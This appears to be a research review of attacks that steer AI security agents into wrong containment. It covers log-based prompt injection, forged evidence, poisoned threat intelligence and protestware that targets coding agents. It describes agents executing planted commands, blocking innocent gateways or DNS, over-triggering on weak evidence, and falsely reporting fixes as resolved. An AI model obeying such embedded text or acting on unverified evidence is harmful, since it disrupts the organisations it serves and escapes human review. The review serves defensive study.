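The Windows test is the most relevant to containment. The record of a failed login correctly gave the name and address of the machine that made the attempt, but the summary gave those of a payroll workstation. It recommended checking that address for malicious activity and looking for repeated failed logins that might indicate password guessing. In the consultant's scenario, the attacker wanted to keep analysts busy with the payroll workstation while the real attack went on elsewhere.

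Suppose a second agent with permission to block addresses received this summary. However convincing the attacker's text was, the outcome would depend on which address the software passed to the blocking tool. If it passed the address in the summary, the agent would block the payroll computer, which had done nothing. If it passed the address in the original record, the agent would block the machine that made the attempt, and the attacker's instruction would have produced only a misleading summary.

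Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, come closest to testing this step with real containment choices. They list a self-inflicted denial of service among the attacker's goals. Their agent chose from a short list of actions, which included blocking an address, stopping a program, deleting a file and disabling a user, and it supplied the target itself. From 54 alerts in three simulated attacks, it proposed 41 actions:

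- For password guessing, it proposed 36 address blocks. All named the correct address, even for an alert to which the researchers had added injected text.
- For a malicious program, it correctly proposed stopping a program but took the target from the wrong field.
- For the misuse of a valid account, it never proposed disabling the account. It proposed four address blocks instead, which the researchers attribute to the prominence of the address in the log.

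A person had to approve each action, and the researchers carried out none of them. Their software would also have rejected the misidentified program as a target because it did not have the expected form. But before blocking an address, the software checks only that it is properly written, so the payroll computer's address would pass. The list of permitted actions would not prevent the block either, because it includes blocking addresses.

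The correct blocks are somewhat reassuring, but the test used one small open model, and the injected text does not seem to have been a determined attempt to substitute another address. Larger tests are needed to measure how often containment is wrong.

### Agents that act on what they read

Whether a wrong conclusion does damage depends on what the agent can do. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that help investigators examine a suspect's disk. Text planted in the files led a read-only agent to relabel incriminating pictures as harmless. When the agent could also write files, it put the attacker's content on the investigator's computer, and when it had network access, it sent a request that alerted the suspect.

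In the Ghostjacking demonstration, an agent in the coding tool Cursor had permission to read Cloudflare's records and change the company's live settings there. The text in the blocked request posed as a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find its website and mail server. The agent changed those records to fix the supposed problem, so the attacker could redirect web and email traffic, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The agent then reported the issue as resolved.

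The same attack worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model. Tenet also found at least 48 organisations whose setup might be vulnerable, including six in the Fortune 500. Both figures come from Tenet, which sells a related product, and someone still had to ask the agent to review the logs. But the attack shows that an agent may act on a log entry if it has the necessary permission. The same access could also cause an outage, because wrong DNS records can make a website unreachable.

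Another of Tenet's attacks hid where the text came from. Seer, the agent of the software error-collection service Sentry, read a fake error report and included the attacker's suggested fix in its analysis. A coding agent then received the fix as Seer's finding and, according to SC Media, ran the attacker's program. An agent that distrusted logs but trusted other agents would have had no warning. A SOC could have the same weakness if one agent investigates and another blocks or isolates based on its findings.

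### What changes when the aim is containment

Text should reach an agent in a SOC in much the same way. Security agents read the same kinds of records and pay particular attention to failed logins and blocked requests, where outsiders can easily insert text. Pasquini and colleagues argue that their attack would transfer readily to AI-driven SOCs because the two kinds of system process data so similarly. This seems reasonable, but they left testing it to future research.

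The evidence on changing an agent's conclusion applies less well here. In these studies, attackers got agents to propose insecure repairs, close alerts or play down attacks, but not to isolate machines on a large scale. The main success rates also come from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. GPT-4.1 resisted AIOpsDoom better than GPT-4o did. Canale's results suggest that current models are more resistant but not immune, though those results also concern attacks that a model wrongly dismissed.

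Making an agent overreact could be easier than making it overlook an attack, because the attacker's failed logins are real signs of hostility that the injected text does not have to explain away. Even a clumsy injection might help an attacker who wants a block, since the AIOps agents proposed countermeasures when they recognised the standard phrases as malicious. That response is a failure only for an attacker with a different goal, such as installing bad software.

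The hardest part for the attacker is aiming the countermeasure at an innocent party. The server normally records the caller's real address in a separate field, so the attacker's text has to make the agent disregard it. An agent with a list of the company's own machines might also find that the supposed intruder is the payroll computer, although it could still conclude that someone had taken that computer over. LevelBlue's models accepted a substituted address, but they had no such list and no tool for checking.

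An attacker who writes one text for many organisations cannot identify the payroll computer by name or address, because these differ at each company. The text would have to name something they all use, such as a cloud service's public address, or describe the target by its role and rely on each agent to look it up. A public address is simpler to supply, but vendors may also find it easier to add to a list of things that agents must never block.

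## How often do language-model agents act against the wrong target?

In most of the tests described so far, agents only proposed actions, and the attackers wanted them to miss an intrusion or weaken a system. Four other tests counted the tool calls agents made. In *OpenSec*, the test closest to the work of a SOC, Barnes (2026) asked four leading models of the time to contain a simulated intrusion. All four models often cut off legitimate systems along with the attacker's.

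### The right target and some wrong ones

Each OpenSec episode simulates an intrusion in 15 steps. The attacker, a language model, sends a phishing email, logs in with stolen details, moves to other machines, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. The defending agent, also a language model, can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or file a final report. The simulator compares the agent's actions with the facts of the intrusion and ignores what the agent writes about them.

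| Model | Episodes with any containment action | Episodes with a wrong containment action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence on the target | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

These figures, including GPT-5.2's 82.5%, count episodes with at least one mistaken containment action, not individual mistaken actions. All four models took a little over four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. According to Barnes, they always identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against other targets. Barnes concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint.

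Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 "partially calibrated" because it investigated for longer and made fewer mistakes, but most of its advantage comes from the 15 of 40 episodes in which it took no containment action. When it did act, it hit a wrong target in 72% of episodes, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. It was also about as likely as GPT-5.2 to act without checking trusted evidence.

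A SOC would count those 15 episodes as failures, because the intruder carried on. OpenSec's overall score rewards correct containment and deducts points for wrong containment, but does not penalize missed attacks. It also caps the deductions, so a model that acts against almost everything can still score well. GPT-5.2 made many mistakes but scored higher than Sonnet 4.5. Barnes warns against using the score alone to decide whether to deploy a model. The rates in the table are simple counts, so the scoring does not affect them.

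The setting may have encouraged the models to act. Every episode contained a real attack, so doing nothing was never the right answer, and the results don't measure how often the models would isolate a machine when there was no attack. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it. However, Barnes noticed during development that models were less willing to act when the evidence lacked realistic labels for its source and reliability. If so, simulations without such labels would underestimate over-triggering, though Barnes gives no figures for this.

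Forty episodes per model is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong containment is about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and 31% to 60% for Sonnet. The paper also lists only 20 scenarios at the difficulty level where it reports using 40, and if scenarios were repeated, the results are even less certain. Human analysts did not attempt the same episodes, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes a person would make under the same deadline.

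Barnes does not break down the wrong actions by type either, even though isolating the wrong server can stop a business and an unnecessary password reset only annoys one employee. A model that mostly made minor mistakes like the reset would be much safer to deploy than one would expect from its overall rate of wrong actions.

### How much of this came from injected text?

Every OpenSec scenario also contained injected text. Barnes counted an injection as successful if the agent made a tool call containing something from that text, such as a domain that appeared nowhere else. Blunt commands succeeded in 0–7% of cases, depending on the model, and complex or multilingual ones in 0–10%. Text that fitted the context of the incident succeeded most often, in 15–25% of cases.

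These rates are too low to explain most of the wrong actions. For GPT-5.2, the three rates add up to 32%, but it took a wrong action in 82.5% of episodes. Even if every successful injection caused a wrong action in a different episode, about half of its episodes would contain a wrong action with no detected injection. For the other three models, the same calculation gives between 25% and 35% of episodes.

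The injected text could still have had effects that this measure misses. It might have named a machine that also appeared in the logs or made the incident look more serious. Barnes would have had to run the same scenarios without the injected text to detect such effects.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison, although its agents run a network rather than defend it. In each scenario, an operator assigns a task, such as investigating lost traffic, and the agent reads a related ticket, alert, log extract or chat message. The agent then chooses one of six simulated tools. Most only look up information or open a ticket, but one changes the network's configuration, which is unsafe without approval. Revealing the network's layout can also be unsafe.

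The researchers ran three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on 40 harmless scenarios and 80 attacks:

| Text the agent read | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.7% (2 of 120) |
| Plain instructions to ignore policy or skip approval | 67.5% (81 of 120) |
| Fake approvals, emergencies, or vendor and security authority | 97.5% (117 of 120) |

Here the attacker's text clearly caused nearly all the unsafe actions. The harmless scenarios were similar to the attacks, not exact copies with the malicious text removed, but this difference could hardly explain such a large gap. The overall rate for the attacks was 82.5%. GPT-5.2 had the same rate in OpenSec, but this is a coincidence.

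The two results are compatible because the agents faced different situations. In NetInjectBench, they investigated lost traffic, a task with an obvious safe first step and little reason to change anything, so the attacker had to supply a reason for drastic action. In OpenSec, the incident already provided one. An agent facing an intruder is expected to intervene, and several machines, accounts and domains may look suspicious.

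NetInjectBench tests far smaller models than OpenSec does, and its agents make only one decision per scenario. None of its six tools isolates a machine, though Shayoni and colleagues suggest adding one that does. The results are therefore good evidence that text can cause a harmful tool call, but they do not measure how often agents contain the wrong target.

### The choice of model and the agent's instructions

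In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested larger models in April 2026, again as agents that fix faults. Shah planted 32 malicious texts in realistic cloud logs, error reports and software build records, and prepared ten harmless records for comparison. The planted commands would have stolen data, changed settings, created resources, given the attacker more access or run the attacker's code. The agents could read the records and issue commands, which the test software intercepted. Eight models each handled every record five times.

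| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command after reading planted text | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
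| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column counts only runs in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, so it understates the attacker's influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, once identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and ran the rest. The edited command did not count as a match, although it would have changed a live setting outside the test.

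Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 31 of the 160 runs where it read planted text, and in none of the 50 runs with harmless records. This suggests that the planted text made it more likely to act dangerously but didn't control what it did. That might be enough for an attacker who wants to cause an outage. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands at about the same overall rate whether it read planted text or harmless records.

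Llama's 44% rate on harmless records is an extreme case of the same problem. Some of these records described incidents that engineers had already resolved and listed the steps they had taken. Shah included them to see whether a model would repeat those steps. A model that treats any command in a log as a task is dangerous even without an attack.

Noticing an attack did not reliably prevent dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 128 of 160 runs but ran a dangerous command in 25. Disguised attacks also worked better, as they did for AIOpsDoom. GPT-4o refused one obvious override in all five runs but obeyed, also in all five, a command that cited an invented company procedure. Microsoft's filter caught only one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when Shah removed the log formatting around them.

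Changing the agents' instructions had a much larger effect. When Shah told the agents to report their findings but not carry out any fixes, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in less than 2% of runs, while Llama still ran it in 30%. None of the models ran a dangerous command after reading harmless records. The report-only instruction works well for an agent that investigates, but an organisation that wants automatic containment cannot tell its agent never to act.

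Warnings about untrusted text are easier to combine with permission to act, but their effect varied between models. In NetInjectBench, such a warning cut the share of attacks that led to an unsafe action from 59% to 4% for Llama3.1-8B and from 93% to 9% for Mistral-7B, but only from 96% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A SOC that tested a warning on one model and later switched to another could lose most of the protection without noticing.

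### Why a false alarm may be enough

An agent that acts on weak evidence could help an attacker even if it never obeyed a hidden command, because it will also act on weak evidence that the attacker has made up. In OpenSec, agents took between 46% and 62.5% of containment actions without checking trusted evidence about the target. Many of these actions were correct because the attack was real, but the agents could not have known that from the sources they had consulted.

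Suppose an attacker sends an employee a phishing email that links to both a fake login page and a file-sharing service the company uses every day. The agent is right to treat the email as phishing, but if it blocks every domain in the email, employees lose access to their files. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection could make this mistake, because the email contains no instructions to the agent.

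The simulated attacker in OpenSec was trying to steal data, and the agents' wrong actions were a side effect. OpenSec therefore did not directly test an attacker who tries to cause wrong containment. Such an attacker could deliberately place innocent systems next to real signs of an attack. This might raise the rate of wrong containment, or the agents might easily rule those systems out.

Agents probably choose the wrong target more often when there are more innocent systems to choose from. The agent that Koutidis and colleagues tested always named the correct address in password-guessing alerts, but each of those alerts concerned only one kind of activity. OpenSec's intrusions spread across emails, accounts and machines, so an agent had more innocent systems to suspect.

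Checking trusted evidence does not always prevent wrong actions. DeepSeek 3.2 checked it most often but still took a wrong action in 65% of episodes. OpenSec counts evidence as checked if the agent retrieved it, but the agent could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### A blocked gateway on a deployed system

OpenSec, NetInjectBench and LogJack put no real network at risk. Nguyen tested a real detection-and-response system in which a language model read logs and its decisions went to a firewall without human approval. The attacker had no access to the security operations center and could only generate activity that a monitored machine would log.

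Three of Nguyen's eight scenarios resulted in a harmful action when the system had no defences. In one, text in a log led the system to block its own network's gateway, the device that connects the network's machines to other networks, causing a denial of service. After Nguyen added defences, including a check on the source of each action's target, none of the eight scenarios succeeded.

Eight scenarios are far too few to estimate a success rate. Three successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, and zero successes out of eight are compatible with a rate as high as about a third. Even those ranges assume that the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, but Nguyen designed them. The scenarios also covered four kinds of attack with different goals, so three in eight is not the rate at which attackers could cause outages. All the results come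 from one model in one deployment, and Nguyen withheld the details that an attacker could reuse, which makes the test harder for others to repeat.

But one blocked gateway is enough to show that an outsider's text can make a real firewall block the wrong address. Nguyen believes this was the first such demonstration on a deployed system. The choice of target also matters, because an attacker who knows nothing about an organisation can safely assume that it has a gateway, but cannot name its payroll computer. The firewall should have been able to refuse this block, since an organisation knows its own gateway's address and almost never has a good reason to block it.

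### Do the older rates still hold?

Success rates for injection go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier published results, and it predicted that blunt commands would make an undefended classifier dismiss 92% of attacks. When they tested a real model, GPT-4o-mini, it dismissed none of the attacks.

Leading models have since become much harder to hijack. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections, so about 2.9% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports average attack success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models. Malicious commands typed directly into the chat hardly ever worked on either generation.

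Anthropic's figures for coding agents are lower still. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the report, Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but that its overall resistance to attacks on agents was broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

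These are the developers' own models, and both companies released newer versions in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. Even so, LogJack's 86% and NetInjectBench's 82.5% are clearly poor guides to how the best models respond to hidden commands. Those figures may still be relevant to a SOC that runs an older or smaller model to save money or to keep its logs in-house.

A low average can also hide large differences between settings. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. With the safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts.

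Repetition matters for logs because an outsider can easily send another failed login. If attempts were independent and the agent failed 2.9% of the time, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. In practice attempts are not independent. Opus 4.6's failure rate of 17.8% on a single attempt would have risen to 99% after 24 independent attempts, but it was still below 80% after 200, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. An outsider also usually cannot see how the agent responded, which makes it harder to improve the malicious text.

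Error rates on security logs may be higher than the developers' averages. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 dismissed 17% of genuine attacks at the first attempt, which is several times OpenAI's average for GPT-6 Sol, though the sample was tiny and the models and tasks were different.

Better resistance to injection is little evidence that a model over-triggers less. The developers' tests measure whether a model follows an attacker's instructions, not whether it isolates a healthy server because the evidence looks alarming. In OpenSec, Barnes found no clear link between injection resistance and over-triggering. GPT-5.2 never followed blunt injected commands but took wrong containment actions more often than any other model tested. OpenSec's rates come from models that are about a year old. Newer models may over-trigger less, but falling injection rates are not evidence that they do.

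Barnes tried once to reduce these errors by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with OpenSec's scoring system, which deducts points for wrong containment. The trained model still acted against a wrong target in 70% of episodes, contained the real threat in fewer than half, and filed a final report in a quarter. Barnes considers the result preliminary and suggests first training the model on examples of successful investigations, or requiring it to verify its evidence before acting.

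## How can one malicious input reach many organisations at once?

In almost all the tests described so far, the attacker's text reached a single organisation or simulation. To make agents at many organisations act at once, an attacker could send the same item to each organisation, or plant it once in something they all copy, such as a threat-intelligence feed or a software package. Sending is faster, but the item arrives as text from a stranger. A planted item may take days to spread and lose most of its wording on the way, but it can arrive with a security company's endorsement.

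| Channel | Cost to the attacker | Reach | Timing | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scanning | Very low | Tens of millions of logs, most of which no agent reads | A day or less | Short text, often word for word |
| Bulk email | Low | Any organisation whose addresses the attacker has | Hours, or longer if an employee must report the message first | The whole message, if it gets past filters |
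| Threat-intelligence feeds | Low if the feed accepts outside submissions | Every subscriber | About an hour to two days before the first blocks | Addresses and domains, but little prose except in written reports |
| Shared malware-analysis services | Low, since uploads are often free | Security vendors and, through them, their customers | Minutes for analysis, days to months for copied verdicts | The file itself, though many recipients see only the verdict |
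| Software packages | High, unless the attacker already maintains one | Everyone who installs the update | Days to weeks | Usually everything |

Attackers who rely on injected instructions depend most on their text arriving intact. False evidence doesn't require any prose, as long as the address or file it implicates arrives intact.

### A poem in 30 million server logs

In the last days of 2015, a group at a hacker congress in Hamburg sent a short poem to almost every public address on the internet, nearly four billion in all. They did this without advance planning, using a free scanning program and the congress's fast connection. The group told Motherboard it estimated that about 55 million web servers were open to connections and that around 30 million of them had probably logged the poem. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks unusual traffic, published a log entry containing the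 whole poem, so the text reached at least one server intact.

The poem began by urging its readers to delete their logs and wipe their machines. Administrators took this as a joke, and an agent reading the same entry today would also need to recognise it as one.

Few agents would see it, though. In Canale's simulated organisation, the language model received at most about 0.5% of each day's events. At that rate, 30 million logged copies would reach a model about 150,000 times if every server sent its logs to such an agent, but far from all servers do. A scan of the whole internet is also easy to notice. The Storm Center traced the poem to the congress's address range, and defenders who recognised a malicious scan could filter out its text.

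Email reaches fewer machines but has a better chance of reaching an agent. Microsoft's triage agent starts work when an employee reports a message, so a mass mailing needs only one employee at each organisation to report it. An email also has room for a full cover story. But mail filters look for identical messages sent in bulk, so the attacker would have to either lose many copies or vary the wording, and some versions might be less persuasive to the agents than others.

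### Forged scans that got Tor relays shut down

In 2024, an attacker used network scanning to spread false evidence without any text. The target was Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through relays, servers run mostly by volunteers. On 20 October, operators of the servers that maintain Tor's list of relays began receiving complaints that their machines were scanning other people's networks. Writing for the Tor Project, gus (2024) explained in *Defending the Tor network* that an attacker was sending the packets with Tor addresses forged as the sender.

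A connection starts with a packet that asks another machine to respond. The response goes to the address in the sender field, so someone who forges that address never receives it and cannot complete the connection. In the attack on Tor, the first packet was enough, because some intrusion-detection systems treated it as a scan and automatically sent a complaint to the company hosting the supposed sender. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) reports that the attacker targeted networks known to send such complaints and honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. It also describes the traffic as password guessing, but that requires a completed connection, so the Tor Project's description of port scanning fits the evidence better.

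Very little traffic could trigger a complaint. One operator in the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024) received a complaint, forwarded by the hosting company Hetzner, about nine connection attempts over two days.

Hetzner passed the complaint on, while another hosting company shut down an operator's relay without a message. One operator lost ten servers at the hosting company IONOS at once and had got only two back when the attack ended. The operator suspected that renting 13 of the company's cheapest servers might have contributed, since that could itself have looked like abuse. According to Osservatorio Nessuno, hosts usually take a machine down after a few notices, mostly without an appeal.

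The Tor Project reported that only a few relays went offline temporarily and that users noticed nothing. Some operators doubted the count, because most people who run relays do not read the mailing list. On 7 November, volunteers and GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, traced the source and got it shut down, but at least one operator still received forged packets afterwards. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Many of the complaints came from one service, WatchDogCyberDefense, which then began working on a way to recognise forged addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*.

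Each network that complained had received a suspicious packet itself, so none was copying another's complaint. But one attacker had sent all the packets. Chung and Mok had expected an attacker to defeat cross-checking between sites in this way.

The campaign also shows that an attacker can sometimes make an innocent party look responsible. If an attacker writes a false story in a username field, the log still records the attacker's real address beside it. But in a record of the first packets of attempted connections, the attacker can forge the source address too. An agent that blocked addresses on that evidence could cut its organisation off from a service that many others also use. Records of completed connections are much harder to forge in this way.

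### Harmless files that got web domains blocked

Threat-intelligence feeds pass on conclusions, so a subscriber may never see the evidence behind them. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced how those conclusions spread. They wrote harmless programs that imitated a keylogger (software that records what a user types) and submitted a different copy to each of 30 antivirus firms, threat-intelligence platforms and sandboxes (services that run suspicious files in isolation). When anyone ran a copy, it contacted a web domain belonging to the researchers, using a name that encoded where the copy had been, and left behind a new marked copy of itself. This let the researchers see when one company passed a file, or only a domain name, to another.

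Companies ran 20 of the 30 files, nearly always within half an hour. Only 17% of the vendors shared what they found, and sharing depended heavily on four companies that collected and redistributed material. One upload to one of these companies led to 507 runs. Domain names spread further than files. Some of the most widely shared names received over 100 lookups a day in their first week, more than 20 times the number of runs.

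Galloway and colleagues ran three experiments with three types of vendor, and in all nine cases defenders blocked or suspended the harmless domain. Services that screen domain lookups for their customers blocked it in four cases, after one hour to two days. The registrar, which had sold the domains, suspended them in six cases, after 8 to 11 days.

In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the imitation keylogger with WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files, and wrapped it in the kind of compression and encryption that malware authors use. Between 31 and 40 of the 72 scanners on VirusTotal flagged each copy, and the registrar suspended the associated domain in all three cases.

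A domain could be blocked even if few companies flagged it. Across the experiments, an average of 27.5 scanners flagged the file, but only about one flagged the domain. Galloway and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the number of scanners that flagged a web address and whether anyone blocked or suspended the domain.

The researchers used new domains with no legitimate visitors. An attacker would find it harder to get an important domain blocked, because vendors can protect well-known domains with lists of exceptions. More than half the indicators that each vendor extracted did not spread beyond that vendor. The study also covered only free services, and paid sandboxes usually keep files private.

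The domain names carried the researchers' coded data intact through several companies. A full domain name can have up to 253 characters, but it cannot contain spaces or most punctuation, which would make it hard to write a convincing instruction. Indicator feeds are therefore better suited to carrying false evidence than to carrying instructions.

### How one wrong verdict became many

When vendors copy each other's verdicts, they can make a mistake look better established than it is. Suppose three vendors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless files. If they judge independently, all three will wrongly flag about one harmless file in 8,000. If two of them copy the first, all three will wrongly flag about one in 20. An analyst or agent who sees only three matching verdicts cannot tell whether the vendors judged independently. Galloway and colleagues warn that shared labels can create an illusion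 of consensus.

In January 2010, Kaspersky showed journalists in Moscow how one company's false detection can spread to others. Its staff created 20 clean programs, added a fake detection for ten of them to Kaspersky's own scanner, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, which shares results with security companies. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten programs, with up to 14 companies flagging the same one, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

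Later accounts of the experiment differ on the number of files because it used 20, of which only ten had fake detections. Reuters reported ten in 2015, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) reported 20 in its reply. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) credited the ten files to a German computer magazine, but the magazine had run an earlier test with a single file. Kaspersky had agreed to add a false detection for that file, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

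The figure of 14 companies overstates the copying. The antivirus firm ESET replied in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one company had only labelled them suspicious. Kaspersky accepted that some scanners might have flagged the files without copying, because they were too quick to flag unfamiliar programs. Results for the ten files without fake detections could have shown how often this happened, but Kaspersky did not publish any.

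A mistake involving Panda, another antivirus firm, is better evidence of copying. In March 2010 Panda released a harmless file that customers could use to check their connection to its servers, and set its own scanner to flag the file as a test. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* reports that Kaspersky's scanner began identifying the file as Bredolab, an unrelated piece of malware, ten days after the first detection, and that more than a dozen other scanners were doing the same by mid-May. Separate companies might all wrongly suspect an unusual file, but they are unlikely to all choose the same wrong name independently. Some of these products may have used the same licensed scanning engine, but a customer comparing their results would still have seen apparent agreement.

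Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, ran a similar test without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and told it they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of all the products did a week later. Dr.Web's own scanner never flagged them. If Sharov's account is right, a few accidental false detections can start the same process.

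The companies had reasons to copy one another, since they received tens of thousands of new samples a day and magazines compared products using large collections of files that nobody had checked individually. A scanner that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose points because its rivals had flagged the file. After arguing about the demonstration, Kaspersky and ESET agreed in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that errors could spread from one vendor to another and bias such tests.

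A security agent that consults VirusTotal, as Google's does, could struggle to tell which of the many services that flagged a file or address had analysed it separately. Unless the agent can find out, its safest assumption is that all the verdicts might come from one source.

### Doctored files and an accusation of sabotage

The demonstration files were useless programs, so blocking them hurt nobody. In November 2012, somebody caused Kaspersky's scanner to flag real files from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Russian email provider Mail.ru and the games platform Steam. In March 2013, Microsoft customers complained that its scanner had quarantined code for their printers. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the printer code. Microsoft had correctly classed the altered copy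 as dangerous, but its scanner then flagged the original because the two were so similar.

Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files altered in this way. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions, and AVG reported about four waves of bad samples a year until early 2013. Anyone could upload a doctored file to a shared service, and several companies could draw the same wrong conclusion from it even if none copied another's verdict.

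In August 2015, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had carried out such attacks for more than ten years. They alleged that staff had doctored common files and uploaded them anonymously to VirusTotal, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish rivals for copying. They declined to describe any particular attack in detail. The company denied the allegations and pointed out that it had been a victim itself. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident.

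Several victims have documented the doctored files well, but the accusation against Kaspersky remains unproven. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare incidents and agree on a response. In 2015, security executives told Reuters that false detections had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily.

### Poisoned reports for a language model

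An attacker can do more with a threat report than with an indicator, because reports contain explanations and advice. Reports also often cover new threats, for which there may be no other source. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *AuthRank* that false reports are especially dangerous in threat intelligence because organisations share it, which amplifies the error. A language model that looks up background information might retrieve a planted report along with genuine ones.

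Researchers proposed giving each document a credibility score, based on the method Google used to rank web pages by their links. A document scores higher if later documents build on it or its authors have a good record. The researchers added documents containing false answers, then tested the system with five questions about well-known hacking groups. It answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only poisoned documents and gave no answer, which is safer than repeating a falsehood but of little use to an analyst during an incident.

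The score could also help an attacker. If honest companies repeated a false claim, their reports would count as support for the original. Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the score, so they did not test attempts to manipulate it. The five questions asked only for facts about the groups, such as which country one was linked to, so a model that gave a false answer would have misinformed its user but not blocked anything.

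An attacker can also plant evidence for honest researchers to find and report. *ARBITRA* (2026), which tests ways of extracting attack techniques from threat reports, cites the 2018 malware Olympic Destroyer, which its makers designed to look like another hacking group's work. The paper also considers attackers who alter the wording of reports in a shared repository. They can do this without any knowledge of the models that will read the reports.

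Language models can misread genuine reports too. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) attributes many errors to the background material that reports contain. A report on one attack may mention other groups or methods, and the model may wrongly list them as part of that attack. Similarly, if a report said that intruders had stored stolen files on a popular cloud service, an agent might treat the service's whole domain as hostile. Every subscriber would receive the same misleading sentence, even though the report's author had done nothing wrong.

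### Text inside software packages

Organisations install many of the same free software packages, often through automatic updates, and each package contains text that an agent may read. On 25 May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, released a version that printed an instruction for coding agents to delete jqwik tests and code. The maintainer opposes generative AI and had warned in the release notes against using this version with coding agents.

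According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), the program erased the line from the screen before a person at a terminal could read it, but the line remained in any captured output. Coding agents read that output when they investigate a failed test. The package did nothing else unusual, so scanners looking for suspicious behaviour had little to find. Its provenance was also genuine, because the legitimate maintainer had written and published the change. As Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) points out, this required no stolen credentials or software flaw.

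Outsiders can sometimes also take over a package. The *Exploit Brief* from the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes using AI agents in critical systems, cites two such compromises from spring 2026. The institute also demonstrated what a compromised package could do to an agent that was supposed to check it.

The researchers altered a local copy of geopy, a Python library for finding places on a map. They added a malicious program and documentation that presented running it as a normal part of a security check. They asked coding agents to test the library's security, using modes that let the agents run a command without a person's approval if an automatic reviewer considered it safe. The agents followed the documentation and ran the program, which would have given an attacker a foothold on the machine.

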